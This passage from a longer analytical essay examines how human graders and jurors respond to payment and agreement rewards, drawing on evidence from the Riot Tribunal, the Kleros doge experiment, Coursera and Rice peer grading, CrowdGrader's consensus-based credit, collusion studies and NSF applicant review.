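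This is strong evidence that people can find an uninformative equilibrium without talking to each other, but weaker evidence for flat pay. The payment rule was not the only difference between the groups, because players with flat pay also couldn't see anyone else's claims. More importantly, honesty took no effort because the candy was on the screen, whereas a grader has to read the essay, and flat pay gives them no financial reason to do so. Gao and colleagues therefore limit their warning about peer prediction to cases where honesty takes about as much effort as strategic behavior.

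The design also made it unusually easy for players to coordinate. They stayed with the same group for the whole game, and the tutorial emphasized that they could claim either candy. Gao and colleagues propose a follow-up that reshuffles the groups every round. They also cite a more favorable result from 2012, in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when a survey used a peer-prediction rule. Unlike the players, the psychologists were not in a repeated game where they could watch and adapt to each other.

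### Paying voters who side with the majority

Riot Games used a similar reward in the Tribunal, which it opened in May 2011 to judge players accused of bad behavior in its online game League of Legends. Voters received a random case with chat logs and game statistics and chose to punish or pardon the accused. Those who sided with the majority earned Influence Points, the game's virtual currency, and Riot's staff audited the results, according to MMOHuts' *League of Legends introduces the Tribunal*. Players cast roughly 16 million votes in the first months and punished 1.4% of all players, according to Ten Ton Hammer's *League of Legends reveals Tribunal statistics to punish or pardon reported players*.

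The safest vote was probably "punish". KitGuru's *Less than 10 per cent of LoL tribunal cases end in pardon* reports that fewer than 10% of the cases one player counted ended in pardon. If the share was similar while Riot was paying, a voter who always chose "punish" without reading the case would have earned the reward more than 90% of the time. The high punishment rate doesn't show that voters did this, since cases began with complaints and most of the accused may have deserved punishment.

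In September 2012, Riot replaced the points with feedback on the effects of each person's votes and a ladder on which voters could compare their records (Moobeat, 2012, *New Tribunal Features*). When Riot's Jeffrey Lin later explained why the company had ended the Tribunal, he said, according to Kotaku, that voters leaned toward punishment because they saw only examples of bad behavior. He also said that the system was too slow and worked only in English.

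Kleros, which runs an online court on the Ethereum blockchain, published much more detail about its test. The test, Doges on Trial, opened on July 31, 2018, to build a list of images of the "doge", a Shiba Inu dog popular in internet jokes. Anyone could submit an image, and others had 24 hours to challenge it. A challenge went to three jurors, drawn from people who had deposited Kleros's tokens. Jurors who voted against the final result lost a deposit to those who voted for it, and the parties could appeal to larger panels.

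By October 23, people had submitted 1,035 images and challenged 135 of them, according to Kleros' *Doges on Trial*. Jurors had cast 905 votes, 70% of them for "not doge", and 155 of 189 voting rounds were unanimous.

Kleros then calculated in *Doges on Trial Part 3* that a juror who voted "not doge" every time without looking would have lost a net 48.9 deposits. A unanimous vote moved no deposits, so she would have gained nothing from the easy cases. When she and two others outvoted one juror, she would have gained a third of a deposit, but each losing vote would have cost her a whole one. This makes blind voting much less attractive than under plain output agreement, where every match pays. But the calculation leaves out fees, which averaged 0.01 ether per vote, so it doesn't show whether she would have lost money overall.

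Jurors could also agree by answering a different question from the one Kleros had asked. Under the written policy, they had to decide only whether an image contained a doge. Eleven disputed images contained both a Shiba Inu and a cat, so the literal answer was yes. Two got onto the list in early August, but jurors rejected the other nine and became less willing to vote "doge" over time. Kleros describes this as a precedent that made rulings predictable. Predictable rulings protect jurors' deposits, but these nine rejections were wrong under the written policy.

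Kleros also noticed a problem like that of the birdwatcher and the woodcock. People submitted portraits of the rulers of Venice, whose title was "doge." A juror who knew this might consider such a portrait a doge but vote "not doge" because she expected the other jurors not to know. Submitters could add an explanation to the image, and Kleros thought this improved the rulings.

Votes were visible on the blockchain as soon as jurors cast them, so late voters could have copied early ones. If they did, jurors should rarely have voted against a majority that had already formed. Kleros counted 11 such votes in 26 split rounds, against about 13 expected if the order of votes was random. The difference could easily be due to chance, but with so few votes, some copying could also have gone undetected.

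Most jurors refused bribes too. Jurors took the bribe in 33 of 163 votes when attackers guaranteed payment through automatic contracts, according to Kleros' *Doges On Trial Curated List Observations Part 2*. Kleros suggests that its early jurors, who used only 49 blockchain addresses, may have wanted the project to succeed. A larger group with more at stake might behave differently.

The best-known failure began when Kleros offered 50 ether to anyone who got a cat onto the list. Someone submitted a picture of an animal in the snow, and because nobody challenged it within 24 hours, it joined the list without a juror seeing it. The submitter then said the animal was a cat and claimed the prize. Kleros refused to pay because the picture did not "clearly display" a cat, and its own jurors upheld the refusal. LexDAO's *The Case of the 50 ETH Doge* criticizes the ruling partly because those jurors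 held Kleros tokens and so had an interest in the result. It also blames the design for giving people too little reason to challenge images, since jurors can't correct a mistake unless someone challenges it.

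## What graders do when only taking part is rewarded: online courses

Kleros's jurors could lose a deposit by voting against the majority. In most online courses, by contrast, students who grade each other lose marks if they don't grade at all, but nobody scores the grades they give. All they gain by reading the work carefully is what they learn and the satisfaction of being fair.

### How peer grading worked on Coursera

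In 2012, Kulkarni and colleagues' human-computer interaction course became the first very large online class to use peer assessment. By June 2013, 79 Coursera courses had adopted it.

Each of the five assignments had a rubric that listed the grading criteria and described poor, adequate and excellent work on each. Right after each deadline, staff graded about a dozen submissions and set eight aside for practice. When peer grading opened the next day, a student graded one of these eight, then saw the staff's grade and an explanation. She repeated this with other submissions until her grade was close to the staff's or she had made five attempts, and could then start on her classmates' work. This practice, known as calibration, trained graders without excluding anyone.

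She then graded five submissions without seeing the authors' names, and finally her own. Staff had secretly graded one of the five, which let Kulkarni and colleagues measure her accuracy. The median of the peer grades normally became the author's grade. A student who skipped either the peer grading or the self-assessment lost 20% of her grade for the assignment.

About 20% of students graded more submissions than they needed to avoid the penalty. When the first assignment of the spring 2012 run was short of graders, one student rallied her classmates, and the ten most active graded an average of 48 submissions each.

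### How close peer grades came to staff grades

Staff graded 99 submissions over the two runs, and these typically received 160 peer grades each. To imitate the real procedure, Kulkarni and colleagues repeatedly drew five of a submission's peer grades at random and compared their median with the staff grade. The overall correlation between peer and staff grades was 0.73.

| Median peer grade | First run | Second run |
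|---|---|---|
| Within 5% of the staff grade | 34.0% | 42.9% |
| Within 10% of the staff grade | 56.9% | 65.5% |
| Below the staff grade | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Above the staff grade | 40.2% | 46.4% |

Most assignments were worth 35 points, so a 5% error was less than two points. Peers were more often too harsh than too generous in the first run, and more often too generous in the second. Neither run showed much grade inflation, although graders had nothing to gain from being accurate.

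Kulkarni and colleagues also give the average absolute difference between peer and staff grades as 3%, but this can't be right for individual submissions. In the second run, 34.5% of the medians were more than 10% off and another 22.6% were between 5% and 10% off. Those errors alone would make the average at least 4.6%.

This accuracy was good enough for a pass/fail course. Kulkarni and colleagues estimate that grading errors affected fewer than 45 students in each run, or about 6%, because errors on different assignments partly cancel out. Letter grades would have required more accuracy, since about 40% of assignments were a full letter off.

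Adding graders brought peer grades closer to staff grades, but with diminishing returns. A single peer grade was within 10% of the staff grade 41% of the time. The median of three was that close 57% of the time, the median of five 60% and the median of eleven 64%. Even 101 graders would have done only about eight percentage points better than five. More graders can cancel out individual errors, but not a general difference of opinion between students and staff.

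The staff grades were also imperfect. In the third run, three staff members independently graded each of 50 submissions, and all three were within 5% of the final grade on only 28% of them, partly because they disagreed about how far a storyboard of users' needs could commit to a particular design. Some of the apparent peer error in the table is therefore probably staff error.

In *Peer Grading in a MOOC*, Luo, Robinson and Park studied a 2013 Pennsylvania State University mapping course on Coursera that gave graders no practice. Each student designed a map that told a story, and classmates scored it from 0 to 12. The researchers analyzed the 1,825 maps that received five peer grades each.

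They first measured how far graders agreed with each other, using a coefficient that is 1 when all the variation in grades comes from differences between maps and 0 when none of it does. The coefficient was 0.26 for one grader's score, so most of the variation came from who was grading. It rose to 0.64 for the average of five scores.

The instructor then graded 93 of the maps, chosen at random. His grades correlated at 0.62 with the median peer grade and 0.66 with the mean. The median protects against a grader who enters an extreme score, but it discards information, and extreme scores were rare in this course.

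Peer grades averaged 9.19 and the instructor's 8.68, which suggests slight inflation. But when the instructor looked at the maps, months after the course, two had disappeared from the web, and he gave both zero. Leaving them out would reduce the gap from about 0.5 points to about 0.3.

### A comparison with teaching assistants on campus

Peer grading should be easier to supervise on a campus than online. *Grading 600+ students* (Aniche, Mulder and Hermans, 2021) describes a first-year software testing course at Delft University of Technology in which 332 pairs of students graded three assignments. Each pair graded its own work first and then one other pair's, using model solutions and a detailed rubric. The assignments counted for 20% of the course grade, and students who didn't grade risked failing the course.

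Of the 906 submissions with both a self-grade and a peer grade, the teaching assistants could afford to check only some. They graded 248 submissions in three groups:

| Group | Submissions | How peer grades compared with assistants' grades |
|---|---|---|
| Self-grade and peer grade more than 25% apart | 87 | About 13 points lower |
| Self-grade and peer grade both above 90% | 62 | About 5 points higher on the second and third assignments, and more on the first |
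| Random selection from the rest | 99 | 0 to 5 points higher on average |

The assignments were worth between 62 and 99 points, so the averages in the last row are close, but individual grades typically differed by around 9 to 11 points in either direction. This group also makes peers look more reliable than they were overall, because it leaves out the submissions on which the team and its peers disagreed most.

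Aniche and colleagues selected the submissions in the first row because the self-grade and the peer grade were far apart, usually with the self-grade higher. An assistant's grade was therefore likely to fall between them, so the row doesn't show that peers were generally harsh. It does show how far off a single peer grade can be, which is a reason to use more than one.

Aniche and colleagues estimate that assistants would have needed about an hour to grade each submission, at a cost of €24,250 for all 970. Peer grading at Delft saved money but took far more time. Each team spent about four hours per assignment grading its own work and another team's, or nearly 3,900 team-hours over the three assignments. That extra time makes sense only if students learned from the grading.

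### Students inflated their own grades

In all three courses, students were more generous to themselves than to others. Self-grades in Coursera's design course averaged 7% above staff grades. In the mapping course, self-grades averaged 10.02 out of 12, compared with 8.68 for the instructor's grades, and the two correlated at only 0.34. Self-grades at Delft were 8% to 10% above peer grades, though about a quarter of teams graded themselves lower than their peers did.

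Two of the courses gave students a reason to inflate their self-grades. The design course let a student keep her self-grade if it was no more than 5% above the peer grade. At Delft, a team received the higher of its self-grade and its peer grade unless an assistant had graded the work. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that some students in the design course overstated their grades on purpose. In the course's second run, more students exceeded the 5% limit and lost the benefit. But people also tend to overrate their own work when nothing depends on the rating, so the incentive may explain only part of the inflation.

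Students on the design course also graded submissions from their own country 3.6% higher, on average, than submissions from other countries. Without the American students, who were the largest national group, the difference fell to about 2%. Graders couldn't see names, so any favoritism had to rely on clues in the work. Kulkarni and colleagues also suggest several explanations other than favoritism. For instance, a grader may better understand an app designed for the place where she lives, or people in different countries may read the rubric differently.

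### Feedback for graders and clearer rubrics

An operator can tell a grader about her bias instead of correcting for it statistically afterward. Kulkarni and colleagues tested this on 756 students. Some saw a note above the grading form saying that the last grade they gave a staff-graded submission had been "too high", "too low" or "just right", and the others saw a blank space. A grade counted as too high or too low if it was more than 10% off.

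The median peer grade was then off by 6.77% on average among students who received the feedback and by 7.74% among those who didn't. The improvement was small but took little extra work, because staff had already graded the submissions. It also shows that some graders would adjust their grading when they had no marks to gain.

Rewriting the rubrics may have helped more. In the first run, graders disagreed less about questions whose answer options had parallel wording. They had trouble with words such as "trivial" and "interesting", which students on campus had learned to interpret from their teachers. For the second run, Kulkarni and colleagues made the wording parallel, replaced vague words and split double questions such as "Is the prototype complete and functional?" in two.

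The typical grading error fell from 12.4% to 9.9% in the second run. That run also had different students and lasted nine weeks instead of seven, so the rubrics may not explain the whole drop. Peers disagreed most on the same questions as staff did, with a correlation of 0.97, which supports the view that the rubrics helped. If trained staff can't agree on what a question means, the problem is probably the question. An operator can find such questions by having two or three staff members grade a few submissions before the course begins.

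### Full marks for programs that didn't work

Peer grades can be close to staff grades on average even if graders miss many serious faults, provided most of the work is good. In *Grading the Graders*, Lu, Warren and colleagues (2015) looked for missed faults directly. Students in their Rice University course on Python programming, offered on Coursera, wrote simple games. Each student had to grade five classmates' programs and their own, with the same 20% penalty for not grading.

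Games are hard to test automatically because someone has to play them. For two assignments, a stopwatch game and a card-matching game called Memory, Lu and colleagues wrote software that simulated long series of clicks and checked how each program responded. They compared the results with the peer grades.

Graders' mistakes overwhelmingly favored the author. When the software found an error that called for deducting at least one point, graders still gave full marks 53% of the time (4,168 of 7,855 grades). When it found no error, they deducted more than one point only 2% of the time (292 of 16,427).

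Someone who gave every program full marks without opening it would have been correct on 68% of these grades, because 68% were for programs with no detected error. As in the example where 90% of items were good, an operator who looks only at overall accuracy could mistake a careless grader for a reasonably good one.

Using the median doesn't solve this problem, because it removes the influence of one careless grader in five but not of three. If each of five graders independently has a 53% chance of giving a flawed program full marks, the median will be full marks 56% of the time.

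Lu and colleagues blame lack of effort rather than malice or lack of ability. They estimate that grading a program properly takes about ten minutes, or an hour for all six. One grader gave a stopwatch program 8 points out of 13 and explained what was wrong with it. Another gave the same program 13, with the comment "Very fancy timer :) Great job." But some of the 53% were probably honest mistakes, since a student who clicks a few buttons can overlook a fault that thousands of simulated clicks would reveal. The software also made some mistakes.

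Graders here were very lenient, while errors on the design course went in both directions, and this difference is harder to explain. The penalty was the same in both courses, so the reward can't account for it. The design students had practiced on graded examples, which may have made them stricter. The assignments also differed. A working game earned full marks, so a student in a hurry had an obvious grade to enter, but a design project has no obvious grade.

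### Asking students to grade the graders

Lu and colleagues then ran a controlled trial to see whether scrutiny from classmates would make graders more careful. They decided against planting submissions with known grades, partly because they expected students to identify those submissions in the course forum. The trial did not affect anyone's marks.

In the experiment, 3,015 volunteers were randomly divided into three groups. Students in the largest group received five submissions, each with six peer evaluations, and rated every evaluation as good, neutral or bad. They later saw classmates' ratings of their grading. Students in the second group saw ratings of their grading but didn't rate anyone else's. The third group graded as usual.

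Lu and colleagues classed a grader's work as a "bad job" if she gave full marks to a flawed program, gave less than full marks to a sound one, or wrote no comments. They classed a wrong score with no comments as a "really bad job".

| Group | Students | Bad job, stopwatch | Bad job, Memory | Really bad job, Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated others' grading and saw ratings of their own | 2,412 | 38.2% | 34.8% | 3.4% |
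| Only saw ratings of their own | 301 | 40.1% | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| Graded as usual | 302 | 40.9% | 41.6% | 4.6% |

By the second assignment, Memory, students had been through the exercise once, and those who had rated others' grading graded badly about six percentage points less often than the rest. Just knowing that classmates would look at their grading made little or no difference. Lu and colleagues conclude that students work harder when they see others making an effort, and they recommend the full exercise for the first assignment or two of a course.

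The exercise changed students' comments much more than their scores. On flawed Memory programs, the median comment from students who had rated others was about a third longer than the median for the other two groups combined. But they gave those programs an average score of 10.29, compared with 10.37 in the other groups, and sound programs averaged about 10.9. They still deducted far too little for faults, so the exercise hardly reduced grade inflation.

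Seeing other people's grading may not have caused the whole improvement. The largest group was already doing slightly better on the stopwatch, before they had seen anyone else's evaluations. Lu and colleagues think these students felt special because they knew they were getting the full version. Only 58% of this group still met the study's requirements at the end of the Memory assignment, compared with 64% of those who only saw ratings. If the extra work drove away the less careful graders, the ones who stayed would look better even if nobody had improved.

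The difference in comments lasted, however. Over the three assignments after the trial, students who had rated others still wrote comments about 30% longer, although the groups had been similar beforehand. The exercise might also have a larger effect on ordinary students. They had more room to improve, since the volunteers' median comment was nearly three times as long as that of students who had submitted to the study's page by mistake.

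### What happened once certificates mattered more

Kulkarni and colleagues warned in 2013 that cheating might increase as online courses came to matter more. Their own students had little to gain beyond a statement of achievement. Coursera later sold certificates that some universities and employers recognized. It also let students start many of its courses whenever they chose, so fewer students were at the same stage and able to grade each other.

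The shortage of graders weakened two protections: having several graders per submission and assigning them at random. A 2021 article by Pat Bowden on Class Central, a guide to online courses, reported that a single person sometimes decided a grade. Bowden once found that she and the same few learners were grading one another's work. Coursera advised learners who were waiting for grades to ask for reviews in the course forum, and some learners joined WhatsApp and Telegram groups to exchange passing grades. Random assignment had kept most colluding players apart in the ESP Game, but it can't do so when learners choose whose work to grade.

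Bowden tested the graders in 2023 by submitting blank or nearly blank work to six Coursera courses, as she describes in Class Central's *Not Just Plagiarism*. Five submissions failed. The other, an unfilled template for a course in Google's design certificate, passed with full marks from both graders.

Some of the others failed only because a second or third grader was more careful. In a project management course, one grader gave full marks and the other gave zero, so the average was 9, below the 15 needed to pass. In a course on sustainable cities, Bowden answered one of six prompts with a sentence about having written a sentence. Her three graders gave her zero, two points and full marks. At least four of the 16 people who graded her work gave full marks to submissions with no real content.

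Six submissions are too few to estimate how often blank work passes, but the test does show why two graders aren't enough. The median of two grades is their average, so one careless grader can raise it a lot. The sustainable cities submission had three graders, so it got the middle grade, which was two points.

Bowden also graded at least ten submissions in each course, and judged 52 of the 60 she checked valid. But in a course on creative problem solving, she judged only five of ten valid. Of the other five, three had no files attached, one was incomplete and one consisted of three copies of an irrelevant 46-page paper in French.

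### Replacing peers with a machine

Coursera has since begun to replace peer graders with AI. Its *AI Grading in Peer Reviews* (2024) describes a test in which a generative AI system graded about 300,000 written submissions using the instructors' rubrics. Learners received a grade within a minute on average, compared with 15 hours from peers. They also received 45 times as much feedback, averaging 326 characters. If the 45-fold figure refers to length, peer feedback had averaged about seven characters.

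The AI was stricter than peer graders. Under AI grading, 72% of submissions passed on the first attempt, compared with 88% under peer grading. AI grades were 3% lower on average, with fewer perfect scores and more zeros for work that met none of the criteria. Coursera calls these differences "signals of increased rigor".

Only trusted grades for a sample of the submissions could show whether the peers were too lenient or the AI too strict, because the pass rates are consistent with either or both. Suppose that, of the same 100 submissions, peers pass 88 and the AI passes 72. If 72 deserve to pass, peers wrongly pass at least 16. If 88 deserve to pass, the AI wrongly fails at least 16. If 80 deserve to pass, the peers are too lenient and the AI is too strict.

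Some of the fall in the first-attempt pass rate could also have come from rougher first attempts, even if the AI and the peers had identical standards. A learner who can get a grade in a minute and try again has less reason to polish her first submission than one who expects to wait most of a day, and Coursera reports that learners with AI grading did submit more attempts.

Other evidence suggests that lenient peers explain at least part of the gap. Graders in the Python course gave full marks to more than half of the programs with detected errors, and some of Bowden's graders gave full marks to blank pages, the kind of work most likely to get a zero from the AI. But the Python figures are from 2013 and a different kind of assignment, so they can't show how much of the 16-point gap was due to leniency.

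Coursera may already have better evidence. Learners could ask for peer grading instead of AI grading, and 7% did. Of these, 84% had failed under the AI. Coursera's staff reviewed such cases by hand to check the AI's accuracy, but the company didn't publish the results. Those results would cover only learners who objected to their grade, and would miss any weak work that the AI had passed. The option to switch also lets a learner who fails under a strict grader look for a lenient one.

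Class Central's *39% of Coursera Courses Have Peer Reviews* counted peer grading in 2,704 of Coursera's 6,939 active courses, and the share had reportedly fallen to about 25% by late 2025. The share would have fallen just as far if all 2,704 courses had kept peer grading while Coursera added about 3,900 courses without it, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that many instructors gave up on it. Scapin (2026), in *Who's Grading You on Coursera?*, takes the harsher view that the company is turning to AI because peer assessment is failing. Coursera has also announced "AI-Powered Peer Review", a tool that scores work immediately and lets learners try again for a better grade.

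Peer graders have started using AI too. *Students' Perceptions of Peer Grading* (Paul, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 107 papers and 414 Reddit posts and comments. Students complained of classmates who hadn't read their work, and one had received scores of 90, 72 and 17 out of 90 for the same assignment. More recently, students on Reddit complained that classmates were using ChatGPT to grade. People with a grievance are more likely to post, so Paul and colleagues can't say how common this is. But a course that rewards only taking part gives students no reason to do the grading themselves. When an operator compares AI grades with peer grades, some of the peer grades may also come from AI.

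## Tying credit to agreement with other graders

On CrowdGrader, students could lose credit for grading a submission differently from their classmates. Most online courses had no penalty for inaccurate peer grading, even if a student gave a broken program full marks. Luca de Alfaro and Michael Shavlovsky built CrowdGrader at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and instructors used it in classes ranging from programming to economics.

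### How CrowdGrader turned agreement into credit

A student submitted her homework and then reviewed about five classmates' submissions without seeing their names. De Alfaro and Shavlovsky (2013), in *CrowdGrader*, give this formula for a student's overall mark:

overall mark = (1 − *w*) × consensus grade for her own work + *w* × share of required reviews completed × review grade

The instructor chose the weight *w*, commonly 25%, which roughly matched the time reviewing took compared with doing the homework. Reviewing a programming submission took five to ten minutes.

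The review grade measured how far a student's grades were from the consensus. CrowdGrader squared the differences, averaged them and took the square root to get her typical error. On a ten-point scale, her review grade was then

review grade = 10 × (1 − typical error ÷ 5.66)

with a minimum of 0. A student who always matched the consensus earned full credit, whether or not the consensus was right.

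De Alfaro and Shavlovsky had first tried a stricter formula, which compared each student with an imaginary grader who picked grades at random from all those the class had given. A student who did no better than this grader got 0. Some conscientious students got 0, especially on the first assignments, when many submissions earned top marks. Suppose 90% of grades are 10 and the rest are 6. The random grader is then usually right and has an average squared error of 2.9. A student who differs from the consensus by four points on one submission out of five has an average squared error of 3.2, so she gets no credit for accuracy even if she matches the consensus exactly on the other four.

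A 2013 conference paper by de Alfaro and Shavlovsky, also titled *CrowdGrader*, still describes the stricter formula. In that version, accuracy accounted for only half of the review credit, and the other half depended on how helpful classmates found the student's written reviews.

The credit did get students to take part. In an essay class where reviewing counted for 2% of the mark, 78 students reviewed for every 100 who submitted work. The figure was 92 in a class where reviewing counted for 15%, and at least 95 in five classes where it counted for 25%. The classes also differed in subject and size, so the weight may not explain the whole difference in participation.

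The grades were also reasonably accurate. On three assignments, the correlation between the consensus grades and an expert's grades was between 0.75 and 0.85. On a fourth, an easy one where most grades were high, it was only 0.39, although the typical gap between the consensus and the expert's grade was 14% to 18% of the scale on all four.

### The class that gave itself top marks

The reward worked much worse in another CrowdGrader class, at a US university that de Alfaro and colleagues don't name for privacy reasons. Its 83 students had 27 homework assignments and graded five submissions for each. The early assignments were fairly easy, and many submissions deserved the maximum grade. As the course went on, more students gave the maximum to everything they graded, reaching 60% of the class by the 13th assignment. Submissions with obvious flaws got high grades, and careful reviewers got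 low review grades for pointing out the flaws.

The instructor then announced a new procedure to penalize this behavior, and the share fell sharply on the 14th assignment. But the hastily introduced procedure didn't work, and students went back to inflating grades and spending little time on reviews.

Suppose a submission deserves 6 out of 10, and one careful reviewer honestly gives it 6 while the other four graders give it 10. One of CrowdGrader's methods for combining grades dropped the highest and lowest and averaged the rest, which here gives a consensus of 10. The honest grade has no effect on the author's result, but it leaves the honest grader four points from the consensus, while the other four match it exactly.

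Her loss depends on how many of her five submissions are like this one. The table shows her loss under the more generous formula if the whole 25% depends on agreement and all the other graders give 10.

| Submissions she reviews that deserve 6 (the rest deserve 10) | Her typical error | Her review grade | Loss on the assignment, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 of 5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
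| 5 of 5 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

A student who gives one honest 6 loses almost half as many marks as she would for giving five, because squaring the differences gives extra weight to a single large one. She loses 8% of the assignment's marks for judging one submission correctly, although De Alfaro and Shavlovsky expected their formula to be forgiving if a student misjudged one. A classmate who gives 10 to everything loses no marks and saves 25 to 50 minutes.

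Inflating grades earns credit only if enough others do it. If the other four graders are honest, a student who gives 10 to work that deserves 6 ends up four points from the consensus. If two of them are honest and two give 10, she is equally far from the consensus whether she gives 6 or 10. Ignoring the time she saves, she therefore gains by giving 10 to everything only once more than half of the class does.

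If 60% of the class always gave 10 and the others graded honestly, giving 10 to a flawed submission would bring a grader closer to the consensus 48% of the time, take her further away 18% of the time, and make no difference the rest of the time.

Easy assignments can help a class reach that point because students lose little credit for inflating grades on them. If 90% of submissions deserve 10 and the other graders are honest, a student who gives 10 to all five of hers has a 59% chance of being right every time, and she loses about 0.35 points out of 10 on average. If half of the submissions deserved only 6, she would lose about 1.2 points. Starting with easy assignments therefore lets students discover that they can skip the reading and lose little credit. If enough of them keep doing so when the work gets harder, the honest graders lose credit instead.

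### What one class can prove

The 60% figure alone doesn't prove inflation. If 90% of submissions deserved top marks, about 59% of honest students would give top marks to all five. The better evidence is that obviously flawed work got high grades and that the share fell when the instructor threatened a penalty. Unless the 14th assignment was much harder, many students had been giving top marks they knew they couldn't defend.

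It is harder to show that the agreement reward was to blame. Many graders in Coursera's Python course also gave flawed programs full marks, although they earned nothing for agreeing. Students at the US university may also have wanted to save time. De Alfaro and colleagues say that honest students noticed what was happening and joined in, to save work and to protect their review grades. Confirming that they wanted to protect their grades would require following individual students to see whether those who lost credit for honest grades were the ones who joined in, or running a similar class without the reward.

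The class shows that an agreement reward can fail to stop grade inflation and can take credit from students who resist it. De Alfaro and colleagues saw the same behavior in more than one class, and later reduced it by having instructors check some of the grades. But they chose this class to illustrate a problem, so we can't infer much from it about how often the problem occurs.

### What predicted errors in 113,169 reviews

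*Dynamics of Peer Grading* (de Alfaro and Shavlovsky, 2023), a much larger study, covers 288 CrowdGrader assignments, with 25,633 submissions and 113,169 reviews, about three-quarters of them in computer science. It was first released as a technical report in 2016. By then, accuracy counted for 15% of the mark and helpfulness for 10% by default, and most instructors kept these weights.

On average, students' grades differed from the consensus by 6.2 points out of 100, and from the instructor's grades by 7.7 points in the 19 assignments where instructors had graded at least 30% of the submissions. The second figure is better evidence of accuracy, because a class that gives everything top marks matches its own consensus exactly. But 15 of those 19 assignments were in computer science. The errors were more than twice as large in the two business assignments and the one English assignment, which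 involved essays.

De Alfaro and Shavlovsky estimated with a statistical model that differences between student graders produced a typical error of 14.2 points, and differences between submissions produced a typical error of 6.4 points.

Large errors, which students mind most, followed a different pattern. When de Alfaro and Shavlovsky used the instructor's grade as the standard, errors of more than 20 points clustered about five times as strongly on particular submissions as on particular students. When they used the graders' consensus instead, the errors clustered about equally on both. The difference comes from submissions on which the graders as a group disagreed with the instructor, so that their grades were errors by the instructor's standard but not by the consensus.

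De Alfaro and Shavlovsky conclude that some submissions are hard to grade. That is plausible, since students sometimes couldn't open a classmate's files or run the code. But the same pattern would appear if a group of graders had all overpraised a weak submission. Rewarding agreement can't discourage either kind of error, because graders who make the same mistake still agree.

Little else predicted errors. Students whose own work was in the bottom 30% made errors about 15% larger than average. The first tenth of reviews submitted were about 10% more accurate than later ones. Students did not get better or worse as they worked through their reviews.

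Very fast reviews weren't especially inaccurate either, and de Alfaro and Shavlovsky take this as a sign that most students were reviewing seriously. But they measured accuracy here by closeness to the consensus, so a student who entered 10 within seconds in a class that inflates its grades would count as accurate.

### Retaliation against strict graders

CrowdGrader asked students to give each review they received one to five stars, and used these ratings to calculate each reviewer's helpfulness grade. This let students punish strict graders. Among the reviews they rated, students gave one or two stars to 44% of those with a grade more than 20% below the consensus, but to only 6% of those with a grade more than 20% above it.

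De Alfaro and Shavlovsky attribute the 38-percentage-point difference to tit-for-tat. They assume that reviews with very low grades are as useful, on average, as reviews with very high ones. This may not be quite right, because a student who couldn't get a program to run might give it a low grade and a useless comment, and that review would deserve one star.

Honest graders in a class that inflates grades are most at risk of this retaliation. If the consensus is 10, a grade of 6 is 40% below it, so a student who gives a 6 can lose credit for both accuracy and helpfulness. CrowdGrader protected strict graders by discarding low ratings that authors gave in response to below-average grades.

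### How common collusion was elsewhere

Song, Hu and Gehringer (2017) asked in *Collusion in educational peer assessment* how much teachers need to worry about students who inflate each other's grades. In a dissertation from the same year, *Data Sharing in Peer-Assessment Systems for Education*, Song looked for such students in 45,991 peer assessments from 309 assignments, pooled from several systems.

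Song flagged students who graded more submissions than average and gave at least 95% of them scores in the top fifth for that assignment. Song also flagged circles of up to four students who gave each other such scores when students outside the circle rated the work lower. Song then removed the flagged assessments to see how much they had raised the average score.

| | Students gave scores | Students ranked the work |
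|---|---|---|
| Assessments by students who scored nearly everything high | 10.0% | 0% |
| Assessments within suspicious circles | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Average inflation, out of 100 points | 1.4 | 1.0 |

These are only suspected colluders. When most of the work gets the maximum score, that score falls within Song's top fifth, so an honest student who happens to review good work can look like a colluder.

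The inflation figures could also be too low, because removing the flagged assessments doesn't remove any leniency that has spread to other students. In the ten assignments with the most blanket high scoring, students whom Song hadn't flagged gave an average score of 95, compared with 85 across all assignments. Song attributes the higher scores to peer pressure, but the work in those ten assignments may also have been better.

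Song found little sign that collusion usually grows during a course. The trend was a rise of about half a point over 100 days. In one course, though, inflation rose from zero on day 28 to 5.7 points on day 99, and in four assignments reviewers suspected of giving everyone high scores did more than half the reviewing. A slide like the one in the class of 83 students therefore seems possible but unusual. Song didn't compare courses that rewarded agreement with courses that didn't, so the results can't show whether the reward makes such a slide more likely.

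Ranking stops students from giving every submission top marks, because only one can come first. CrowdGrader originally used rankings, but students disliked ranking their peers and many skipped the step, leaving each new submission at the bottom of the list. On the first assignment, they placed the new submission above an earlier one only 36% of the time, when about half would be expected. De Alfaro and Shavlovsky switched to grades, which students liked much better but which also let them give every submission top marks.

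### Grant applicants who judged their competitors

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research, tried a similar reward with professionals. It was receiving more proposals than its reviewers could comfortably handle, so in 2013 it had applicants to its Sensors and Sensing Systems program review one another's proposals. NSF's *Information to Principal Investigators (PIs) Planning to Submit Proposals* sets out the rules, which were based on a scheme Michael Merrifield and Donald Saari devised for allocating telescope time.

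NSF planned to divide the proposals into groups of 25 to 40. Each applicant had 30 days to review and rank seven proposals from her group, or NSF would disqualify her own proposal. She had to put them in the order she expected the whole group to choose, even if she preferred a different order. A proposal got six points from each reviewer who ranked it first, five from each who ranked it second, and so on. The totals determined the group's ranking.

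Each applicant's own proposal then received a bonus based on how well her ranking matched the group's. NSF counted how many places apart the two rankings put each of the seven proposals, and added up the differences to get *Q*. A perfect match gives a *Q* of 0, and the exact reverse gives 24.

bonus = 2 × *a* × (24 − *Q*) ÷ 24

Here *a* is the average gap in score between neighboring proposals, so a perfect match moved an applicant up about two places. A random order has an average *Q* of 16 and would move an applicant up about two-thirds of a place. An applicant who predicted the group perfectly therefore gained only about 1.3 places more than one who guessed. The program director treated the final ranking as advice when deciding what to fund.

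Applicants couldn't win this bonus by praising everything, because each had a fixed total of 21 points to distribute. They were also competing for the same money, whereas a student usually loses nothing by giving a classmate an undeserved 10. But applicants were explicitly told to predict others' judgments, so one who admired an unusual proposal but expected others to dislike it was supposed to rank it low.

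Critics compared this to the economist John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, in which judges try to pick the face that other judges will pick. *Incentives, Quality, and Risks* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2013) reports that Merrifield and Saari themselves considered a bias toward safe proposals the greatest potential problem. De Alfaro and Shavlovsky accept the objection for grants but expect little harm in homework, where students aren't competing for a few places. In their experience, students were more willing than teaching assistants to reward originality.

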